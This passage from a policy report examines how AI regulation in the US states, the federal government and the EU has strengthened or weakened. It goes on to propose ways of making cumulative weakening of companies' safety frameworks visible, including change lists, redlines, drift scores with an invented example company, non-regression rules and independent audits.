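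With little federal law on advanced AI, much of the debate is now about pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. The first large attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would pre-empt state laws. Gallagher points out that its recommendations contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. In July, the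 Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the administration cannot pre-empt state law by itself.

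In Congress, a House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. That version would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

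In November, Trahan outlined a different approach, in which stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If a hypothetical federal rule gave companies ten days to report a serious incident, a state law with a shorter deadline would survive under Trahan's approach but not under the other.

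| State | Deadline today | If federal law replaces state law | If federal law is only a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| B | 15 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| C | None | 10 days | 10 days |

Replacing state law with a federal rule would weaken oversight in state A and strengthen it in the other two states. Whether pre-emption weakens oversight overall therefore depends on how strict the federal rule is and how many people the strictest states protect. Since companies usually release the same model across the country, one strict state can also protect people elsewhere.

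At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, argued that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for smaller firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states must be able to respond to new risks and that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Using its own assumptions, CCIA estimates that federal pre-emption of state rules would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

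Federal pressure may affect state AI bills even without a federal statute. Fiefia's bill in Utah, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

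Colorado's case is more serious because the law had already passed. The state's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department then challenged it in court. In May, before any court had ruled and before the duties began, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have influenced the outcome, but the earlier postponement shows that legislators already had doubts about the law.

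### Bills that became weaker before they became law

California's SB 53 is often compared with SB 1047, a tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and might give the public a false sense of security.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
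|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Ban if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban in the law itself |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million for each violation |

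SB 1047 would generally have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the limit on a first fine for those models would have been more than $10 million. SB 53 is much weaker. But SB 1047 was vetoed, and California had no comparable law on catastrophic risk before SB 53, so the ledger counts SB 53 as a strengthening. The veto shows how much legislators had to give up to get a law enacted, which is evidence of political pressure but not of a rule being weakened.

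New York's RAISE Act is harder to classify. The legislature passed it in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That version would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, dropped the ban and brought the text closer to California's law. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days.

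It makes more sense to treat this as a narrowed bill than as a weakened law, because the amendments were a condition of Hochul's signature and the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. A strict coder could still call it the weakening of an enacted law, since Hochul signed the original text before the amendments passed. Once in effect, the law will place duties on advanced developers that New York did not impose before.

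Other states have moved the same way. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026, although CCIA had asked for a veto. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, a kind of check that California dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. That count gives a sense of how active the states are but not how strict, since an AI bill can also loosen a rule or fund research.

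### The White House accord

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The accord is voluntary, so it belongs with the companies' own promises rather than with laws. No authority can fine a company for ignoring it. It could still improve oversight if the companies appoint capable auditors and publish the auditors' findings. But if Congress later treated it as a reason to drop a binding audit duty, the accord would have contributed to a weaker rule.

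### What the ledger shows

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. The next table compares the rules of December 2026 with three earlier baselines.

| Baseline | EU | US federal government | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2022 | Stricter | About the same for advanced AI | Stricter |
| End of 2023 | Stricter | Looser | Stricter |
| Start of 2025 | More duties apply, but the timetable and several duties are looser than the adopted text | Looser | Stricter in several states, looser in Colorado |

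Whether governments' AI rules appear to be getting weaker depends partly on the starting date. At the start of 2022, the EU had only a proposal for an AI law, and the US federal government did not generally require developers of advanced models to report their safety tests. Since then, the EU and several US states have added substantial rules. The federal government introduced a reporting requirement through Biden's 2023 executive order and later removed it. It has also added narrower measures, such as a 2025 law against sexual deepfakes. If the comparison starts at the end of 2023, just after Biden's order, the federal government appears only to have weakened its rules.

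Whether the EU's rules have weakened since the 2025 baseline depends on whether we compare the duties in force or the adopted text. At the baseline, the AI Act was law but none of its duties applied. By December 2026, companies had to obey the bans, the rules for general-purpose models and most of the transparency rules, but they also had more time to comply and some lighter duties than the EU had promised in 2024. The duties in force are the right measure of what protects people today, but the adopted text is better for detecting drift because changes to it show whether legislators are retreating from what they decided.

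Whether delays are counted can also change the result. Of the nine Omnibus changes in the European table, six are looser, two are stricter and one is unclear. Without the three delays, three are looser and two are stricter, or three of each if the two new bans count separately. As with companies' commitments, these counts are a poor measure of the changes' importance.

Another option is to count a delay in proportion to the time lost. Over the ten years from August 2026, a 16-month delay removes about 13% of the period in which the duties for high-risk uses would have applied. This is fairer than treating the delay as a repeal, but the figure is too low if many unchanged systems stay exempt after the deadline. It also assumes the EU will not postpone the duties again.

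These changes don't amount to a general decline in governments' AI rules. The federal government weakened its oversight of advanced AI openly, through a single revocation. The EU has substantially amended its AI Act once, and one revision can't establish a trend. Colorado comes closest to governance drift because it postponed its law and then replaced it with a weaker one, but those are only two steps. Meanwhile, several states have passed rules where there were none.

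### Why governments prefer quiet cuts

Political scientists have found that governments often avoid removing policies openly. *Dismantling Public Policy* (Bauer, Jordan and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes four strategies by whether a government decides to cut a policy and how visible its action is.

| | Low visibility | High visibility |
|---|---|---|
| **No decision to cut** | Default: let a policy weaken by failing to update or fund it | Symbolic action: announce cuts but leave the policy largely intact |
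| **Decision to cut** | Arena shifting: move the policy to another body or level of government | Active dismantling: repeal it openly |

Politicians have a reason to weaken oversight quietly when the people who would lose from it might punish them. Openly repealing a rule gives opponents a date, a vote and someone to blame, while leaving an agency with too few inspectors may give them none of these, even if it harms the agency's work just as much.

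Postponement is visible, since the EU voted on it and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marked every change in colour within days. But it attracts less opposition than a repeal because the people affected have not yet received the protection. The companies that gained extra time know exactly what they gained, but a job applicant whom an AI system rejects in early 2027 is unlikely to know that the system would have faced stricter rules under the old timetable.

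Failing to prepare for a rule can then create the case for delaying it. National governments were responsible for setting up the authorities that were late, and they also voted for the postponement in the Council of the EU. Underfunding could therefore weaken a rule twice, first by leaving it without enforcers and then by making its start date look unrealistic. This does not show that any government held back on purpose, because new agencies are often late and the standards were a separate problem.

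The machinery change resembles arena shifting, since the duties are moving from the AI Act to another law. The EU has told the Commission to write matching requirements into that law, so the shift need not reduce protection. The American campaign for pre-emption is a clearer example. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, the administration turned to litigation, grant conditions and an agency's policy statement, none of which needed a vote in Congress. If Raposo is right that the Omnibus left the Act's real burdens in place, its promise of simplification was partly symbolic.

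Governments sometimes weaken AI rules openly. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump had good reason to publicise the revocation to supporters who wanted it. Governments are more likely to weaken a policy quietly when it is popular or when its defenders can block a repeal.

A strategy's form is therefore weak evidence of motive, and an honest postponement can look the same as a quiet cut on the day it passes. The EU's use of the extra time will be more informative. By August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on how the high-risk duties fit with existing product rules, and specify which duties it will limit for products that other laws already cover. If those texts are late, or if national authorities are still not in place when the high-risk duties are about to apply, the EU will be able to give the same reasons for a second delay.

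## What would make a cumulative weakening visible in time?

Three American states have passed laws that make AI developers explain changes to their safety frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice contains similar duties. All these rules deal with one revision at a time. Some proposals would extend them, and others would make rules harder to loosen.

### What the rules already require

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Legislature did not define the term, so each developer makes the first judgement about what counts. Developers may redact the text to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the removed information for five years.

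New York's RAISE Act has the same yearly review and 30-day deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois adopted both requirements and added an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Zacherl (2025) helped to draft the EU's text and reproduces it in *Code of Practice*.

| | US state laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
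| Trigger | A material modification | Any update |
| What the company writes | A justification | A changelog describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date |
| Deadline | 30 days, to the public | Five business days, to the EU's AI Office |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may be inadequate or the company may not be following it |
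| What the public sees | The new framework, which California lets companies redact in part | A summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce severe risks |

Neither California's approach nor the EU's is clearly better. Californians can read most of the framework but may learn of a change a month late. The AI Office receives the unredacted text within about a week, but the European public may never see it.

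California also requires its Department of Technology to assess, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether definitions in the state's own law, such as "frontier model", still cover the most advanced models. This could catch an outdated computing threshold, though the department can only recommend changes.

### Why a justification is not enough

The invented company that once had outside experts test every major new model later limited them to reviewing the company's own tests. It could describe this change in at least three ways.

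| Form | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Justification | "Our staff know our models best, and recent releases have taught us to use outside expertise more flexibly." |
| Changelog | "We updated the section on outside experts to reflect lessons from recent releases." |
| Enumeration | "Section 2, outside testing. Old: outside experts test every major new model. New: outside experts review our tests. Direction: weaker." |

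The justification gives a reason and the changelog points to the right section, but someone reading them would not learn that the company now runs the tests itself. A regulator might reject statements with so little detail, though SB 53 doesn't specify what a justification must contain.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the company would be taking a risk if it called this revision a strengthening. The ban is less useful against vagueness, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The law also doesn't require developers to keep old versions online, so a reader comparing the texts may need to have saved the earlier one.

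### Listing and marking every change

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require a developer to list every material change to a commitment, and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. The list would be most useful for deletions, because nobody can find a missing promise by reading the new version. On the strict reading, companies describing their changes did not identify 23 of the 31 commitments they removed, or six of the eight they moved elsewhere.

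Zhu's twelve revisions involved about 59 commitments each, so at ten minutes per commitment, a company would need only about ten hours to list the changes in a revision. A harder problem is that the company would decide which changes are material and whether they strengthen or weaken the rules. Readers could challenge its list only if they had both versions.

Redlines solve part of this problem, because software produces them automatically and they show every change. But if a company reorganises its framework, almost every paragraph may appear as both deleted and inserted, and a weaker promise is easy to miss among hundreds of marked lines. Zhu warns that companies could comply in form alone by marking every edit without flagging the material ones.

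The two duties work better together, since readers can use the list to see where to look and the redline to check that the list is complete. A regulator could also ask companies to publish a reorganisation as a separate version before making material changes.

Under both duties, the company still compares each version only with the previous one. To show cumulative change, it would also have to publish a list of changes and a redline against a fixed baseline, such as the version in force when the law took effect. This would require it to keep old versions. Signatories to the EU Code already promise to keep earlier versions of their technical documentation for ten years after a model's release, and a similar promise could cover frameworks.

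Agreeing on the baseline may be hard. xAI's first draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, so almost any later text would look strong beside it. Another company's first version might contain a promise that it soon found unworkable. A regulator could require the baseline to be a complete framework and let a company replace it only if it did so openly. The next few revisions would then be compared with both the old and new baselines.

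A stated risk tolerance would be a steadier reference point. This is the highest probability of a given harm that a company will accept, for example a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A company could rewrite all its procedures without changing that number, and any change to the number would be obvious. Stelling and colleagues recommend explicit tolerances partly because they make weakening visible, but all twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining them. Nobody can yet reliably estimate such probabilities for advanced AI, so an unchanged number could be falsely reassuring.

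### A review when the total passes a limit

The EU Code already requires an early review after certain events, such as a serious incident that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable. Accumulated loosening of the rules could also trigger one. An independent reviewer would score each revision by how much it loosened the rules, keep a running total, and open a review when the total passed a published limit.

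Here is a one-page report on an invented company, Larkfield. The reviewer adds one point for each weakening and subtracts one for each strengthening or new commitment. Points count double for two core commitments, one on outside testing and one on failed tests, which the reviewer chose in advance.

**Drift report: Larkfield safety framework, version 4 (June 2026)**

Baseline: version 1 (March 2025), with 20 commitments. Fifteen are unchanged, five are weaker, and Larkfield has added two.

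| Version | Subject | Old text | New text | Direction | Points | In Larkfield's account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Test results | Published at release | Published within 30 days of release | Weaker | +1 | Yes |
| 3 | Outside testing (core) | Outside experts test major models | Outside experts review Larkfield's tests | Weaker | +2 | Partly |
| 3 | Board review | Every six months | Every year | Weaker | +1 | No |
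| 3 | Staff complaints | None | A named contact | New | −1 | Yes |
| 4 | Failed tests (core) | Larkfield delays the release | Larkfield delays the release or adds safeguards | Weaker | +2 | Partly |
| 4 | Internal monitoring | Staff read every alert | Staff read a sample of alerts | Weaker | +1 | No |
| 4 | Older models | None | Yearly test results | New | −1 | Yes |

Allowance per revision: 0.5. Alarm level: 3.

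| Version | Score | Running total | Change since baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 point looser |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 points looser |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 (alarm) | 5 points looser |

Larkfield replied: "We accept four of the five weakenings. Outside laboratories had an eight-week waiting list, so we now run the tests and ask them to check our work. We dispute the change to internal monitoring. A new automated system reads every alert first, and our staff now spend more time on the serious ones."

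The reviewer responded, "If Larkfield is right about monitoring, the running total is 2.5 and there is no alarm. We have asked for records showing how many serious alerts the new system misses, and will publish our conclusion by 1 September."

The report does not show whether the changes were justified. The waiting list may be a good reason to change who runs the tests, and the review would examine whether it is.

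The report marks the core commitments and gives the total change since the baseline, which makes the alarm harder to game. False alarms are tolerable if the alarm only opens a review, because they take some staff time but don't block a release. If the alarm automatically blocked releases, companies would have much more reason to dispute every point.

### Making it harder to loosen a rule

A company could also adopt a slower procedure for loosening its framework than for tightening it. For example, a stricter rule might apply immediately, while a looser one would need 60 days' public notice. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can publish a change up to 30 days after making it.

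Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. A 60-day notice period would have kept the old standard in force until mid-July, so Anthropic would have had to meet it, rely on the temporary measures its policy allowed, or delay the release.

The delay could do harm if the old rule were dangerous, for instance if a required test turned out to reveal how to make a weapon. An emergency exception could solve this, provided the looser rule expired after a few months unless the company completed the normal procedure. Mixed changes would also be hard to classify, and companies would have a reason to call them improvements.

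Non-regression rules go further by forbidding a reduction in protection or allowing it only under strict conditions. France adopted one for the environment in an August 2016 law on biodiversity, according to *Principe de non-régression* (2016), a French legal article that calls the rule a new pillar of environmental law. As quoted by the Conseil d'État (2019), France's highest administrative court, the rule allows only "constant improvement" in the protection that environmental laws and regulations provide. The rest of the definition, which appears in an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, requires authorities to take account of current scientific and technical knowledge.

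The Conseil d’État (2017) had to decide what counts as regression when the government changed the rules on environmental assessments. Large motor-racing tracks and sports venues had previously needed an assessment in every case. Under the new decree, officials would decide case by case whether one was necessary. The court found no regression, because projects likely to do significant environmental harm would still need an assessment. But it annulled two provisions that exempted smaller tracks and venues altogether.

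The court later struck down looser rules on artificial lakes in wetlands after several environmental groups challenged them. The Conseil d'État's *Environment* explains that only another law can override the principle. A French minister can therefore tighten an environmental rule by decree but may need parliament to loosen it. The 2016 law also banned neonicotinoids, a group of pesticides harmful to bees, but in 2020 parliament passed a law that temporarily let sugar-beet growers use them again.

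Some French legislators objected that the principle made procedures more cumbersome and the law less certain, and proposed repealing it. Legislators also warned, in another amendment in the Assemblée nationale, that it might paralyse economic activity. These warnings do not show how heavy a burden the principle has been in practice. It was still in force when the court considered the lake rules, which the environment minister had loosened in July 2024.

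EU labour law has a narrower rule against weakening protections. An agreement on fixed-term work, which the EU made binding in 1999, bars governments from using its implementation as a reason to reduce the general level of protection for workers. In the Mangold case (2005), Germany had allowed employers to freely offer fixed-term contracts to workers aged 60 and over, then lowered that age to 58 and later to 52. The EU's Court of Justice held that the clause did not forbid this, because Germany was trying to help older people find work, not implementing the agreement. The court ruled against the German law for a different reason, age discrimination.

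In the Angelidaki case (2009), the court held that a reduction can breach the clause only if it affects the general level of protection. A cut that affects few workers, or that other safeguards offset, may not breach it. This leaves employers and governments room to adapt, but it also allows a series of small cuts if courts judge each one separately.

The 2020 trade agreement between the EU and the UK sets a fixed baseline for labour protections. Neither side may let them fall below their level at the end of 2020 in a way that affects trade or investment. Failing to enforce the rules can also count as a reduction, so the agreement covers some weakening that happens without a change to the written rules.

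The French approach has an advantage for AI because it compares the protection that rules provide instead of their wording. It would allow a company to replace a full test of every model with a quick screening test, as long as every potentially dangerous model still got the full test. It might also allow OpenAI's 2025 exemption for models derived from safer ones, if OpenAI could reliably detect when such a model had become much more capable.

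The reference to current knowledge also reduces the risk of preserving mistakes, since a company could drop a test that no longer measured anything useful. But an AI company often holds most of the evidence, so it should have to show that protection has not fallen, and someone must be able to challenge its claim. Environmental groups could bring the lake case themselves, but only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.

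### Who writes the standards and who checks them

A company cannot weaken a standard it does not control. Gallagher suggests copying American accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a non-profit, writes the rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which a government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to develop ways of achieving them.

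When an American listed company chooses to change its accounting method, it normally has to recalculate earlier years' results under the new one, and its auditor must state whether the new method is preferable. An equivalent rule for AI would require a company to assess its earlier models under the new rules and publish the new results alongside the original ones. Readers could then see which models the old rules would have blocked and the new ones would allow.

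Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes as a critic, argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The people who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter faced the same problem. They warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations, which once covered a handful of models, could cover hundreds within a few years. They recommended updating the code about every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases.

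Their work shows that independent experts can write such a standard, though it took nine months. They also recommended that the AI Office have 100 staff in its safety unit and a separate team to follow developments at the frontier, because nobody had been assigned to do so. A body could begin with practices that some companies already follow. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

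Independent bodies can still give way to pressure. In 1994, after strong opposition from companies and the US Senate, the Financial Accounting Standards Board dropped its plan to make companies count stock options as an expense, and it adopted the requirement only ten years later. An AI standards body would therefore need to publish its own redlines and baselines too.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, says auditors must check whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps.

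An auditor who has only the current framework will treat every earlier weakening as normal. If a company cuts its required board reviews from two a year to one, then holds one, it passes the audit. Giving the auditor the baseline and every later version would reveal such changes with modest effort, and the auditor could also certify the company's list of changes. Because auditors can examine internal records, they could also detect weakening in how the rules are applied that outsiders would miss.

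But the company hires and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Gallagher adds that an audit is of little use if the framework requires little. For example, an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework.

### Would companies promise less?

A company that weakens a strong promise may attract more criticism than one that never made a promise. If public reports make such criticism more common, a cautious legal department might replace "will" with "may" in the first version of its company's framework. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Companies could respond by improving their frameworks or by making them vaguer.

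Reports can reduce this incentive by showing how strong a framework is as well as how much it has drifted. Suppose company A's score on a fixed set of criteria falls from 34% to 30%, while company B's stays at 18%. A report on drift alone would make company B look better, although company A still promises much more. A table could also distinguish between promises a company kept, weakened or never made, so that readers don't mistake the absence of a promise for good behaviour.

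Companies may also publish a thinner document for the regulator, as Gallagher argues Anthropic did with its Frontier Compliance Framework. Under SB 53, a company could do this by covering the ten subjects the law lists while making few firm commitments, which would leave little to weaken.

The EU Code sets a firmer minimum, though signing it remains voluntary. Signatories must have a framework that is at least state of the art. For the main categories of severe risk, they must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A vague framework would not satisfy these terms if the AI Office enforced them.

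A legislature could also extend the duty to list changes so that it covers every document in which a company makes safety commitments, including voluntary ones. This would stop companies from avoiding scrutiny by splitting their promises between two documents, but they might respond by withdrawing the voluntary one. A legal minimum for what the mandatory document contains would limit how much protection the public could lose if they did.
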